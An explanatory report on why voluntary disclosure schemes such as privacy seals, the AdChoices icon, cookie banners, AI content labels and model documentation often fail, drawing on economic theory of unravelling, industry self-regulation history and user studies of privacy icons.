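# Why voluntary disclosure icons fail, and what that means for AI labels

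## How disclosure icons, consent banners and AI labels are meant to work

A disclosure scheme is an organised way of telling people a fact about a product or its maker through an icon, seal, banner, label or published document. Online schemes date from the late 1990s, when websites began collecting personal data from visitors who could not see what happened to it. They first covered privacy and have since spread to artificial intelligence. Social media platforms label images and videos made with AI, and AI developers publish documents about how they trained and tested their models. Some schemes are compulsory. Many are voluntary, meaning that no law requires a company to join, and in these the industry usually writes and enforces the rules.

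The common worry is that a disclosure stays on display without changing what people know or do, or how the company behaves. Judging whether that has happened requires knowing what each scheme is meant to do for the people who see it and the company that shows it.

### Privacy seals

A privacy seal is a badge that a certifier grants or sells to websites that promise to follow the certifier's privacy rules. The best known is TRUSTe, founded in 1997 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and CommerceNet, an industry consortium. TRUSTe's mission statement presented the seal as a way to reconcile users' worries about privacy with websites' need for self-regulated standards. According to Xconomy's *The VeriSign of Privacy?* (2011), a site could display the seal if it disclosed its privacy policy and paid a licence fee.

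The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, described TRUSTe's certification procedure in a complaint against the company, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015). A client had to meet TRUSTe's requirements on openness, verification of its practices and the choices it gave consumers. TRUSTe checked by scanning the site with software, interviewing the client, collecting documents and reviewing pages by hand. A client that passed had to post a clickable seal on its privacy policy page, and TRUSTe promised to recertify it every year. Clicking the seal opened a page on TRUSTe's own website that listed the client's name, the seals it held and the validity date of each. A page on truste.com is much harder to fake than a picture of a badge, which anyone can copy.

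TRUSTe at first planned three icons, for good, acceptable and bad privacy policies. No site wanted to post the bad one, and the icons looked too alike, so TRUSTe settled on a single badge. According to a 1999 account quoted in Galexia's *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy* (2008), the badge meant only that a site had a privacy policy and had not, as far as TRUSTe knew, violated it. Sites paid TRUSTe for certification, which also limited the standard. A TRUSTe fact sheet lists seal revenue of $3.1 million at the end of 2004 and 2,598 participating websites in September 2006. In July 2008, the month TRUSTe changed from a non-profit to a for-profit company, its chief executive, Fran Maier, said that it would not attract companies if it required every user's consent to any use of personal data.

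The business, now called TrustArc, also offers a *Responsible AI Certification*. TrustArc assesses the client, reports the gaps the client must close, and then issues the TRUSTe seal and a letter of attestation, with a review each year.

### AdChoices

AdChoices is the small blue triangle in the corner of many online ads. It marks behavioural advertising, which the FTC defines as tracking people's online activities to target ads at them. An advertising network with code on thousands of websites can use a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, to recognise the same browser on each site. It can then use the pages a person visits to infer what they might buy.

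The advertising industry built its icon scheme under threat of legislation. In 1999 a group of ad networks announced the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) and proposed self-regulatory principles to the FTC. In July 2000 the agency praised the principles but still recommended legislation, as Komanduri and colleagues recount in *AdChoices? Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* (2011). No federal privacy law for online advertising followed. The FTC held a public meeting on the subject in November 2007, and its staff issued revised principles for the industry in February 2009. Under these principles, websites should give users clear and prominent notice of behavioural advertising and an easy way to choose whether their data is collected for it. Because privacy policies were long and hard to understand, the staff also encouraged firms to design separate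 disclosures, and the industry responded with the icon.

In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Jon Leibowitz* (2009), issued with the staff report, Jon Leibowitz, then an FTC commissioner, warned that industry would "certainly invite legislation by Congress" unless it regulated itself better, and that this could be its last clear chance. The advertising trade associations had begun drafting principles in January, and they published seven on 2 July 2009. In *Key Trade Groups Release Comprehensive Privacy Principles* (2009), the Association of National Advertisers presented them as a direct response to the FTC's calls. Leibowitz, by then the agency's chairman, repeated the phrase "last clear chance" in his *Statement of Chairman Jon Leibowitz on the Trade Associations' Privacy Principles* (2009). The icon programme opened on 4 October 2010. In *Industry Associations Launch Behavioral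 Advertising Self Regulatory Program Involving Icon* (2010), the law firm Morrison & Foerster wrote that the programme was meant to give consumers more control and avoid unnecessary government intervention.

A company registers at AboutAds.info and gets the icon from the Digital Advertising Alliance, which the trade associations set up. The alliance owns the icon and licenses it, a contractor on the launch told AdExchanger. In a guide for businesses, the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB, 2015) told website operators to show the icon on every page where other companies collect or use data for behavioural ads. The founding rules, IAB's *Self-Regulatory Principles for Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009), are looser, letting an ad network put the link in or around the ad, arrange for the website to carry it elsewhere on the page, or have its name listed on an industry site that the website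 links to. From 2011 the Direct Marketing Association and the Council of Better Business Bureaus took on monitoring and complaints, according to the IAB's launch announcement.

The icon measures about 13 by 13 pixels, and only some ads add the word "AdChoices". *Tracking the Trackers*, by Hernandez, Jagadeesh and Mayer, describes an earlier proposal for a large insert with phrases such as "Why did I get this ad?". Clicking the icon opens a notice about data practices, and from there the user can reach a page that lists the participating companies. The user ticks some or all of them and submits the form, and the page stores opt-out cookies in the browser. When the browser next loads an ad from one of the selected companies, that company's server should find the cookie and not use browsing history to choose the ad.

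The opt-out covers targeted ads, but most of the data collection behind them can continue. The 2009 principles give consumers a choice over "the collection and use of data for Online Behavioral Advertising purposes". The definition of such advertising excludes data a website collects for itself. It also excludes "ad reporting", which covers logs of page views and details of the browser, the site and the time of the visit, when companies use them for purposes such as statistics. A company can therefore keep recording the activity of a person who has opted out, provided it does not use the record to target ads. Hernandez and colleagues note that members must offer an opt-out from ads based on tracking, not from tracking. The Digital Advertising Alliance later widened its rules to cover data gathered across websites for other purposes, as the law firm Hunton reported. In 2016, however, it still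 told users of its opt-out page that participating companies "may still collect information for other purposes".

Cookies are also an unreliable way to store an opt-out. In 2009 Leibowitz noted this flaw in the NAI's older tool: people who care about privacy tend to delete their cookies, which also deletes the opt-out. AdChoices stored opt-outs in cookies too. The alliance responded with a browser extension. The current version, the Digital Advertising Alliance's *Protect My Choices*, protects the cookie and also stores the choice as a signal that participating companies can read if they support it. The choice applies only in the browser where the user made it. Users need separate tools to opt out in phone apps and to opt out for the scrambled email addresses and phone numbers that companies use to recognise people across devices, as the alliance's Canadian branch explains in DAAC's *Industry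 Alert*.

### Cookie banners

A cookie banner is a pop-up asking visitors whether they accept tracking. The Council of the EU's website has a simple example above the press release *Digital rulebook* (2026), with a short explanation of optional cookies and buttons to accept all cookies or only the necessary ones.

Websites show consent banners to meet a legal duty. Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive covers storing and reading information on a person's device, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs what companies then do with the personal data. Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe* outlines this two-step arrangement. A site needs consent for any cookie it does not strictly require, and the consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Neither law prescribes the banner, and the site owner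 chooses its wording and buttons, usually from templates in rented consent software.

To use consent banner software, a site owner adds the supplier's script to each page and sorts the site's trackers into categories such as statistics and advertising. On a first visit, the script should load before the trackers, show the banner, record the answer and the time, and allow only the categories the visitor accepted. If advertising companies are involved, it also sends them a coded version of the answer. On later visits, it reads the stored answer instead of asking again. The visitor's control depends on how the owner sets up the software, because a tracker filed under "necessary" runs whatever the visitor clicks.

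An opt-out signal lets users set a preference once in the browser, which then sends it to every site. Several US states, including California, recognise one such signal, Global Privacy Control, and the European Commission proposed a similar mechanism in November 2025, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reports. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, dropped the mechanism from its draft in June 2026. Its position of October 2026 would keep the banners and make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, as Rijo reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The European Parliament had taken no position by then, so the duty to ask for consent had not changed.

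### AI labels and machine-readable marks

An AI label is a notice on or beside a post saying that someone made or altered the content with AI. The label can appear because the person posting ticks a disclosure box, because the platform tags what its own AI tools produce, or because software finds evidence of AI in the uploaded file. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which collected social media platforms' policies in mid-2025, describes some platforms that require users to disclose and others that only encourage it. Platforms also define AI-generated content differently. TikTok counts any image, video or audio that machine learning has "generated or modified", while the art site Pixiv counts only works in which AI carried out all or most of the production. A drawing retouched with AI could therefore need a label on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

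Unlike visible labels, machine-readable marks are meant for software. Some are metadata, which is information stored in the file alongside the picture or sound. Under Content Credentials, the standard of an industry coalition called C2PA, the tool that makes or edits a file adds a metadata record of what it did and signs it cryptographically so that software can detect later tampering. Other marks are invisible watermarks, which are faint patterns in the pixels or the sound itself. Metadata can hold a whole editing history but is lost when someone takes a screenshot. Watermarks survive more handling but usually carry much less information.

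Marks and labels are meant to work together. An AI tool writes a mark into an image as it creates it, someone posts the image, and the platform's software looks for marks it can read and shows a label if it finds one. No step relies on the honesty of the person posting. But no label appears if the tool wrote no mark, if the file lost it on the way, if the platform does not look for that kind of mark, or if the platform finds it but decides that a small edit does not need a label. A viewer who sees no label cannot tell any of these cases from an ordinary photograph.

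### Model documentation

Model documentation describes the AI system itself. Researchers, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in 2018 as a short sheet recording a model's intended uses, its performance for different groups of people and its limits. System cards are longer and also cover safety tests and protective measures. Risk reports give the developer's argument that a model's dangers are acceptable. The developer's staff usually run most of the tests, decide which to report, and publish the documents around the release date, sometimes with findings from outside testers they invited. People can chat with the model without ever seeing these documents, which serve engineers who build on the model, researchers, journalists and regulators.

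### Three questions inside "voluntary"

Calling a disclosure scheme voluntary conflates three questions: who must disclose, who designs the disclosure, and who checks it. A law can settle one and leave the others to industry.

| Scheme | Who must disclose | Who designs the disclosure | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy seals | No one by law; sites that buy a seal accept its rules | The certifier | The certifier, which the sites pay |
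| AdChoices | No one by law; participating companies accept its rules | Advertising trade associations | Trade bodies, which can refer cases to government |
| Cookie banners | Sites under EU law that use non-essential cookies | Site owners and consent software suppliers | National regulators |
| Visible AI labels | Users, under platform rules; some companies, under EU and Chinese law | Mostly the platforms | Mostly the platforms |
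| Machine-readable marks | AI companies that adopt a standard; others under EU and Chinese law | Industry standards groups and AI companies | Software that reads the mark; regulators where a law applies |
| Model documentation | Developers, by their own commitment; laws in the EU and some US states compel parts | Mostly the developers | Mostly the developers, with some outside testers |

Cookie banners are the exception in the table because the law requires companies to ask for consent. A bad banner is therefore poor evidence about voluntary schemes. It is better evidence of what happens when companies design the disclosure themselves and regulators check only a few of them. Seals can also combine voluntary and mandatory elements. TRUSTe's children's seal was optional, but it certified compliance with a mandatory FTC rule.

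### The chain from display to effect

For a disclosure to do its work, six things have to happen in turn, and different evidence bears on each.

1. The disclosure appears where the rules require it. Auditors test this by visiting many pages or posts, by hand or with crawling software, and counting.
2. It is true. This takes a comparison between the claim and the conduct of the site, the certifier or the developer, and the best material often comes from regulators who can demand internal records.
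3. People notice it. Eye-tracking and questions about what people remember from a page measure this.
4. People understand it, taking it to mean what its makers intend. Surveys and experiments ask what an icon means or what a click on it would do.
5. People act on it. Logs of clicks and opt-outs show uptake in daily life, and randomised experiments show whether a label changes what people believe or share.
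6. The company honours the action. Researchers refuse tracking and then watch the browser's traffic for trackers that should have stopped.

If each of the six links in the chain worked for 80% of people, independently of the others, the whole chain would work for about 26%. If any one link works for almost no one, the whole chain fails. A good result at one link is therefore little evidence that the others work. An experiment that shows people an icon in the middle of a screen and asks what it means tests comprehension, but not whether they would have noticed the icon in the corner of an ad.

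The last two links differ between schemes. With AdChoices, users act by opting out, and honouring that choice means no longer showing them targeted ads. A viewer of an AI label has no request to submit, but can act on the label by doubting the content, checking it or not sharing it. Some platforms also let users control how much AI content appears in their feeds.

A disclosure can also have an effect even if no customer reads it, because a regulator can hold a company to a promise it has published. In 2009, Leibowitz warned that the FTC would go after companies that broke their promises about how they use data. A disclosure that few consumers use can therefore still matter, as long as someone with the power to enforce the promise checks whether the company keeps it.

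## What economic theory predicts about voluntary disclosure

Economists argue that companies will disclose information even when no law requires it. Companies with the best news gain by reporting it, so buyers learn to think the worst of those that report nothing. That gives companies with the next-best news a reason to report too, and so on down the market, in a process economists call unravelling. Few disclosure schemes have worked this well. The argument is most useful for identifying the conditions that voluntary disclosure depends on, since each unmet condition can make a scheme fail in a different way.

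### The unravelling argument

The argument is a response to an older worry about markets in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad. All products then sell at the same price, and sellers of bad ones prefer to keep quiet. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe the result, which economists call adverse selection. If the going price is too low, owners of good cars keep them while owners of bad cars still sell, so the quality of the cars for sale falls.

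*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, by the economist Sanford Grossman (1981), shows that under certain assumptions a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying. It assumes that sellers cannot lie, because buyers can check any claim afterwards at no cost, but that they may reveal as little as they like. In Grossman's example, a seller offers closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven. By the same reasoning, they should conclude that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number, even a low one. This holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

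Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who may hide facts about a product but may not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything hidden is bad, so the salesman reveals everything. The model has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores the salesman's reports and the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom set it aside as unnatural because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information, but it is a fair description of a decorative disclosure.

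### A market of five firms

Suppose five firms have quality 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, and buyers pay what they think a firm is worth. A share *a* of buyers is attentive and values silent firms at the true average of the firms that are silent. The other buyers assume 60, the average of the whole market, no matter which firms have stayed silent. On average, then, a silent firm earns

*a* × (average quality of the silent firms) + (1 − *a*) × 60.

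| Firms still silent | Their average quality | Value of silence if *a* = 1 | Value of silence if *a* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 60, 40, 20 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 40 | 40 | 54 |
| 40, 20 | 30 | 30 | 51 |

If every buyer is attentive, disclosure unravels down to the worst firm. The firms at 100 and 80 disclose because they would earn only 60 by staying silent. A silent firm then earns 40, so the firm at 60 discloses. That lowers a silent firm's earnings to 30, so the firm at 40 discloses too. The firm at 20 earns 20 whether or not it discloses, because buyers now know that a silent firm is the worst one.

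If only 30% of buyers are attentive, the top three firms still disclose, but the firms at 20 and 40 stay silent. Buyers value both silent firms at 51 on average, so the firm at 40 would lose 11 by disclosing. If *a* is the share of attentive buyers, the firm at 40 discloses only when 30*a* + 60(1 − *a*) is less than 40, so *a* must exceed two thirds. Even if 65% of buyers read silence correctly, the two worst firms would still stay silent.

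### Conditions that fail in practice

The share of attentive buyers is an empirical question, which Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The second player then guessed the number. The second player earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher guess, whatever the number was. If disclosure unravelled, first players would reveal every number from 2 upwards, and second players would guess 1 when shown no number.

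Instead, players revealed high numbers and hid low ones. How much they hid depended closely on how they expected guessers to react, and on average those expectations were accurate. Many guessers were not sceptical enough about a blank, at least without repeated feedback.

Laboratory conditions probably suited the theory better than conditions on the web do. The guessers knew that another player held a number and had chosen to hide it, whereas a visitor to a website has to notice that a badge is missing. Visitors also get almost no feedback, since they rarely learn what a site did with their data. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concluded that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". One way is to give a disclosure a fixed place, so that people can see when the place is empty.

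The theory also assumes that someone can check the claims sellers make. Grossman contrasted the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Privacy promises are closer to the doctor's claim, because a visitor to a website cannot see whether the company sells its records or how long it keeps them. Grossman's remedy for qualities that are hard to check was a warranty on something buyers can observe. A carmaker cannot easily prove that it builds cars well, but it can promise to pay if one breaks down. Harm from misused data is seldom as visible as a breakdown, and people can rarely trace it to one company.

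Even true claims can mislead if buyers cannot tell what is missing. Milgrom's main result requires that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which he called an extreme assumption. In a second version of his model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer still draws sound conclusions, but only because he knows how many facts there were. A reader of an AI developer's system card usually doesn't know how many safety tests the developer ran. If the card reports ten, the developer may have run ten or fifty.

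Disclosure can also be expensive for an honest company because of fees, paperwork or lost customers. Suppose that disclosing costs each of the five firms 15 and that all buyers are attentive. The firm at 40 stays silent, because it would keep 25 by disclosing and earn 30 by saying nothing. If only 30% of buyers are attentive, the firm at 60 stays silent too, because it would keep 45 by disclosing and earn 54 by saying nothing. Disclosure costs alone or inattentive buyers alone would leave two firms silent, and both together leave three.

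An AI label may impose a disclosure cost if audiences engage less with labelled posts. Many viewers will also take the label as bad news, unlike the labels on Grossman's boxes. Unravelling gives photographers a reason to prove that their pictures are real, but it gives people who post generated pictures no reason to label them. Once photographers offer proof, viewers should grow suspicious of pictures without it. That could happen only if viewers could check the proof and noticed when it was missing.

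A certifier can check claims on buyers' behalf, but if it depends on fees from the firms it judges, it loses income whenever it refuses one. TRUSTe's chief executive gave a similar reason for not requiring stricter consent. The certifier also has a reputation to protect, which gives it a reason to be strict, since a badge that any firm can buy should lose its value. That incentive is weak, however, if few buyers know what the badge requires.

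Lax standards also affect which firms apply. Suppose all five firms can buy the same badge and buyers value every holder at 60. The badge triples the worst firm's value to buyers, while the firms at 100 and 80 do better by proving their quality some other way. The badge therefore attracts the firms that most need a better reputation, which is a form of adverse selection. Benjamin Edelman later tested this prediction on websites with privacy seals.

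### Self-regulation as a way to forestall law

The unravelling argument assumes that firms disclose information for customers. The history of AdChoices, the advertising industry's response to threatened legislation, suggests that legislators can be a more important audience. Suppose an industry expects a law that would cost it 100 and puts the chance of that law at 50%. A voluntary scheme that costs 10 and cuts the chance to 20% reduces the law's expected cost by 30, even if no consumer ever uses the scheme. If the chance later falls to 5% for other reasons, the scheme can save at most 5, which is less than its cost. The industry therefore has reason to build something legislators will notice, but less reason to maintain it once the threat fades.

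In a chapter on environmental codes written by American trade associations, Jennifer Nash found them only in industries that the public and government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. The best-studied is Responsible Care, which the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted in October 1989, after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people polled did not distinguish one company from another.

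Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that every member of the association had to adopt the scheme's ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to run programmes to reduce waste, for instance, but did not say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check the reports, and the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

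King and Lenox expected two problems in a scheme without penalties. Poor performers might join to hide among better ones (adverse selection), and members might appear to follow the code without doing the work (moral hazard). But they also considered that meetings, embarrassment in front of peers and shared know-how might improve members' conduct without formal sanctions.

They tested these ideas with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which American factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 chemical facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business.

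Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were larger and better-known firms, which had more reputation to protect. Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. That gap lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but few firms joined or left during the period, so the test had little data to work with. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the scheme did harm, and more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would make them look dirtier.

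King and Lenox compared the result with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that earlier research credited with making American nuclear plants safer. The institute had a government regulator behind it and had twice given that regulator its own assessments. In one of those cases, the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders," because members have their own interests to protect and outsiders can't punish conduct they can't see.

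The chemical industry later moved in this direction. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), it said it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), King later argued that effective schemes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

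Privacy schemes have a harder task. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both publish their emissions, and they thought such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Websites file no such reports on what they do with personal data. The chemical companies were also protecting a good name they all shared, which King and Lenox called a "reputational" commons. An industry can protect its good name by changing what people think of it, without changing the conduct that damaged that name.

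### Whether disclosure works at all

Legal scholars have had a similar argument about mandatory disclosure. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred disclosure rules, covering everyone from mortgage lenders to dog breeders. They then reviewed studies of whether such rules improve people's decisions and concluded that they regularly fail. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed".

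Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize the standard notice, written in advance for everyone who faces a certain kind of decision, though they do not claim that information never helps. For such a notice to work, lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must present them well, and people must read, understand and use them, often while facing many other notices. They think so many steps must go right that failure is built into the method. They also argue that disclosure displaces better regulation, because lawmakers can require a notice and move on. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they urged policymakers to decide which problems need a real regulatory response and to work out what would help. Most of this applies equally to voluntary notices, whose readers have no more time or patience.

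*Defending Disclosure*, a reply in The Regulatory Review, accused the sceptics of ignoring many cases in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. In a more substantial defence, *Full Disclosure*, Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil (2007) analysed eighteen American and international policies and conceded that such policies are "frequently ineffective or counterproductive". Unlike the sceptics, they think success has identifiable conditions. The information must be accurate, the rules must keep ahead of companies looking for loopholes, and the design must start from what ordinary people need.

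Fung and colleagues describe successful disclosure as an "action cycle". People notice and understand new information, then change what they buy or do, and companies respond to the change. A company that expects customers to react may improve before they do. Food labels and restaurant hygiene grades are the usual examples.

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the psychological research, concludes that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive it but a significant effect on those who provide it, "sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse". One mechanism is the telltale heart effect, in which companies overestimate how closely others will read what they publish, and so improve their conduct. Moral licensing can worsen conduct, because a person who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel freer to act on it.

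The chemical plants may be an example of the good effect. Few Americans read the Toxics Release Inventory, yet the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade that King and Lenox studied, among both members and non-members of Responsible Care. The inventory cannot explain the whole decline. Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, and the data begin in the inventory's first year, so there is no earlier trend for comparison.

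The two camps therefore disagree less about whether people read disclosures than about whether disclosure can work without readers. A study finding that hardly anyone clicks an icon supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that people rarely read disclosures, but it leaves open whether the icon changed the company's conduct. The defenders' case is weaker for voluntary schemes, because a company that would have to change its conduct can decline to join or choose what to reveal. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Using Disclosure as a Smokescreen* reports that Loewenstein himself has warned against using disclosure in place of stronger regulation.

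### What the evidence can test

These arguments lead to predictions that audits, experiments and usage data can check:

- If unravelling works, the companies with the best practices should join a voluntary scheme first, and people should distrust those that stay out. If adverse selection dominates, members should be no better than non-members, and possibly worse.
- If people do not read silence as bad news, they should treat an unlabelled picture as genuine even when they know that some AI pictures carry labels.
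- Voluntary disclosure should be rarest where it costs the discloser most, and where nobody else can detect the omission.
- Model documentation should vary in which tests it reports, and developers should be more willing to publish flattering results than awkward ones.
- If industries adopt schemes to forestall law, compliance should weaken as the threat of legislation recedes, unless outsiders can inspect companies and punish them.
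- If the defenders are right, companies should change their conduct after a disclosure becomes compulsory and easy to check, even when few customers read it.

Theory cannot supply numbers such as the share of people who notice a missing icon or the cost of a label to the person who posts it. A regulator also cannot tell from a low disclosure rate alone whether to educate buyers or make disclosure cheaper. In the five-firm market, the firm at 40 stays silent if too few buyers are attentive, but also if all of them are attentive and disclosure costs more than 10. The models also assume that buyers care about the quality in question. If most people are indifferent to whether a website shares their data, websites gain nothing by disclosing careful practices and lose nothing by staying silent about careless ones.

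## Experiments and surveys on whether people understand privacy icons

Economic models of voluntary disclosure assume that buyers see a disclosure and read it correctly. For AdChoices, that means spotting the icon, realising that it concerns tracking, and expecting a click to lead to an opt-out. Academic researchers have tested these steps since 2009, before the advertising industry had settled on the icon, and have mostly found that people miss or misread it. But in the industry's latest survey, 85% of Americans recognised the icon. Much of this gap comes from differences in the questions asked.

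### A study made before the industry chose its icon

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Online Behavioral Advertising "Icon" Study*, which began in May 2009, tested short notices above web ads on 2,604 American adults. Stanford CIS (2011), an internet law centre, described the forum as an industry-funded advocacy group. The forum says the advertising agency Ogilvy designed the symbols. Two academics, Mary Culnan and Manoj Hastak, wrote the final report.

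Participants saw a web page with a symbol and a short phrase above an ad, and the researchers tested whether they remembered this notice. Participants then saw the page again and answered questions about what the notice meant. Finally, they saw a text of about 20 words that appeared when the cursor moved over the phrase. It explained that information about the visit helped select the ads they saw and linked to an opt-out.

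In one study, researchers combined two symbols, "Power I" and "Asterisk Man", with seven phrases. "Why did I get this ad?" and "Interest based ads" generally conveyed the meaning best. "AdChoice" and three others did less well, but still did better than the control, "Sponsor ads". The choice of symbol hardly mattered. The longer text worked, but the researchers doubted that any of the short phrases communicated well enough without a campaign to educate consumers.

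The industry then adopted a symbol from outside the study, a lower-case "i" in a sideways triangle, and paired it with "AdChoices", which is nearly identical to "AdChoice", a phrase that had finished behind the top two. Using a new symbol probably did little harm, since the two in the study performed almost equally, but the phrase mattered more. "AdChoice" did do better on some questions, where people who saw it were less likely to agree with decoy statements unrelated to the notice's purpose.

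The study also found that only 24% of people were comfortable with targeted ads, but 40% were when the question mentioned openness and a choice. In *Future of Privacy Forum "Icon" Survey* (2010), a presentation to the FTC, Culnan said the researchers still did not know how well people understood behavioural advertising or whether they would opt out if they could.

### What people thought a click would do

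In December 2011, over a year after the icon's launch, a Carnegie Mellon University team that included Hastak ran a larger test of how the notices worked in practice. The team recruited 1,505 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, and reported the results in *What Do Online Behavioral Advertising Disclosures Communicate to Users?* (Leon, Cranshaw and colleagues, 2012). According to team member Lorrie Cranor's *Privacy Tool User Studies* (2012), they advertised the study as an "Internet usage survey", with no mention of privacy in the title. The study took 24 minutes on average and paid $1.

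Participants browsed a mock-up of the New York Times website, where the ads carried an icon and usually a tagline, a short phrase beside the icon. The icons and taglines came from earlier research or existing notices. Afterwards, half of the participants remembered the ads, but only 12% correctly remembered the tagline.

The researchers then showed participants the notice again and asked what it suggested and what would happen if they clicked it. They also tested the landing pages where AOL, Yahoo!, Microsoft, Google and Monster explain targeted advertising and offer an opt-out. *Privacy Notice and Choice in Practice* (Cranor, 2013) gives the results for each tagline. The table shows the percentage who thought each statement "definitely" or "probably" true.

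| Tagline | The ad reflects sites I visited (true) | A click leads to an opt-out page (true) | A click lets me buy ads here (false) | More ads will pop up (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did I get this ad? | 80% | 28% | 18% | 46% |
| Interest based ads | 68% | 17% | 29% | 57% |
| Learn about your ad choices | 66% | 34% | 32% | 51% |
| Configure ad preferences | 58% | 50% | 15% | 42% |
| AdChoices | 58% | 27% | 45% | 56% |
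| No tagline | 34% | 20% | 27% | 57% |
| Sponsor ads (control) | 26% | 16% | 45% | 63% |

Adding the tagline "AdChoices" to the icon raised the share of people who recognized that an ad was targeted from 34% to 58%. It had much less effect on whether they knew they could opt out. Only 27% expected a page where they could refuse tailored ads, compared with 20% without a tagline, and with roughly 215 people per tagline that difference could be due to chance. Of those who saw "AdChoices", 45% wrongly thought a click would let them buy advertising space, compared with 27% of those who saw no words. "Sponsor ads" misled just as many. Leon and colleagues called "AdChoices" a "meaningless contraction" that people might take for a brand, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Studies Show Users Confused By Targeting Icons*.

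No tagline was good at conveying both the targeting and the ability to opt out. "Why did I get this ad?" was best at revealing the targeting, but few people who saw it expected an opt-out. "Configure ad preferences" was best at suggesting a choice, but half the participants still missed it. With every tagline, at least 42% thought clicking would bring up more ads, which gave them a good reason not to click.

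People who reached the landing pages often misunderstood what opting out did, too. MediaPost reported that 63% of participants thought it would stop online tracking, but most ad networks promised only to stop targeting ads.

Participants rated statements the researchers had written, so some may have agreed with ideas they would never have thought of themselves. Interviews are a useful check on this. For *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* (2012), Ur, Leon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon interviewed 48 Pittsburgh residents without technical backgrounds. According to MediaPost, five thought the icon was meant to inform people about tailored ads, and none connected it with data collection. Ten thought it was aimed at advertisers, and one of them compared it to "a 'place ad here' kind of thing". Cranor reported that none realised a click would lead to an opt-out page. The researchers had selected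 people interested in testing privacy tools, so the general public would probably have done no better.

The advertising industry measured how often the icon appeared, not how many people noticed or understood it. In November 2011 Peter Kosmala, a former managing director of the Digital Advertising Alliance, wrote that the alliance had "revolutionized consumer education and choice" by delivering more than 10 billion notices a day.

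### Icons for California's privacy law

In California, researchers tested an icon before the state adopted it. A law in force since January 2020 lets residents stop companies selling their personal information. The draft regulations required a link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" or "Do Not Sell My Info", and allowed an optional button or logo without specifying one. *Toggles, Dollar Signs, and Triangles* (Habib, Zou and colleagues, 2021) tested 11 icons developed with graphic designers, and then various wordings, on nearly 3,000 Mechanical Turk participants in all.

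Most of the icons failed on their own. People took a crossed-out dollar sign to mean that something was free or that a shop refused cash. The most successful was a toggle, a sliding switch with a tick on one side and a cross on the other, which people associated with accepting or declining something. The team made it blue because green or red might suggest that the switch was already on or off.

In the main experiment, 1,468 people each saw an icon, a link text or both, in one of 23 versions, on a screenshot of an invented online shoe shop. Of those who saw the blue toggle beside "Privacy Options", 93.4% thought it would definitely or probably lead to choices about their personal information. This was mostly because of the words, since "Privacy Options" performed about as well with other icons or with none. A dollar sign or the alliance's own triangle did much worse without words.

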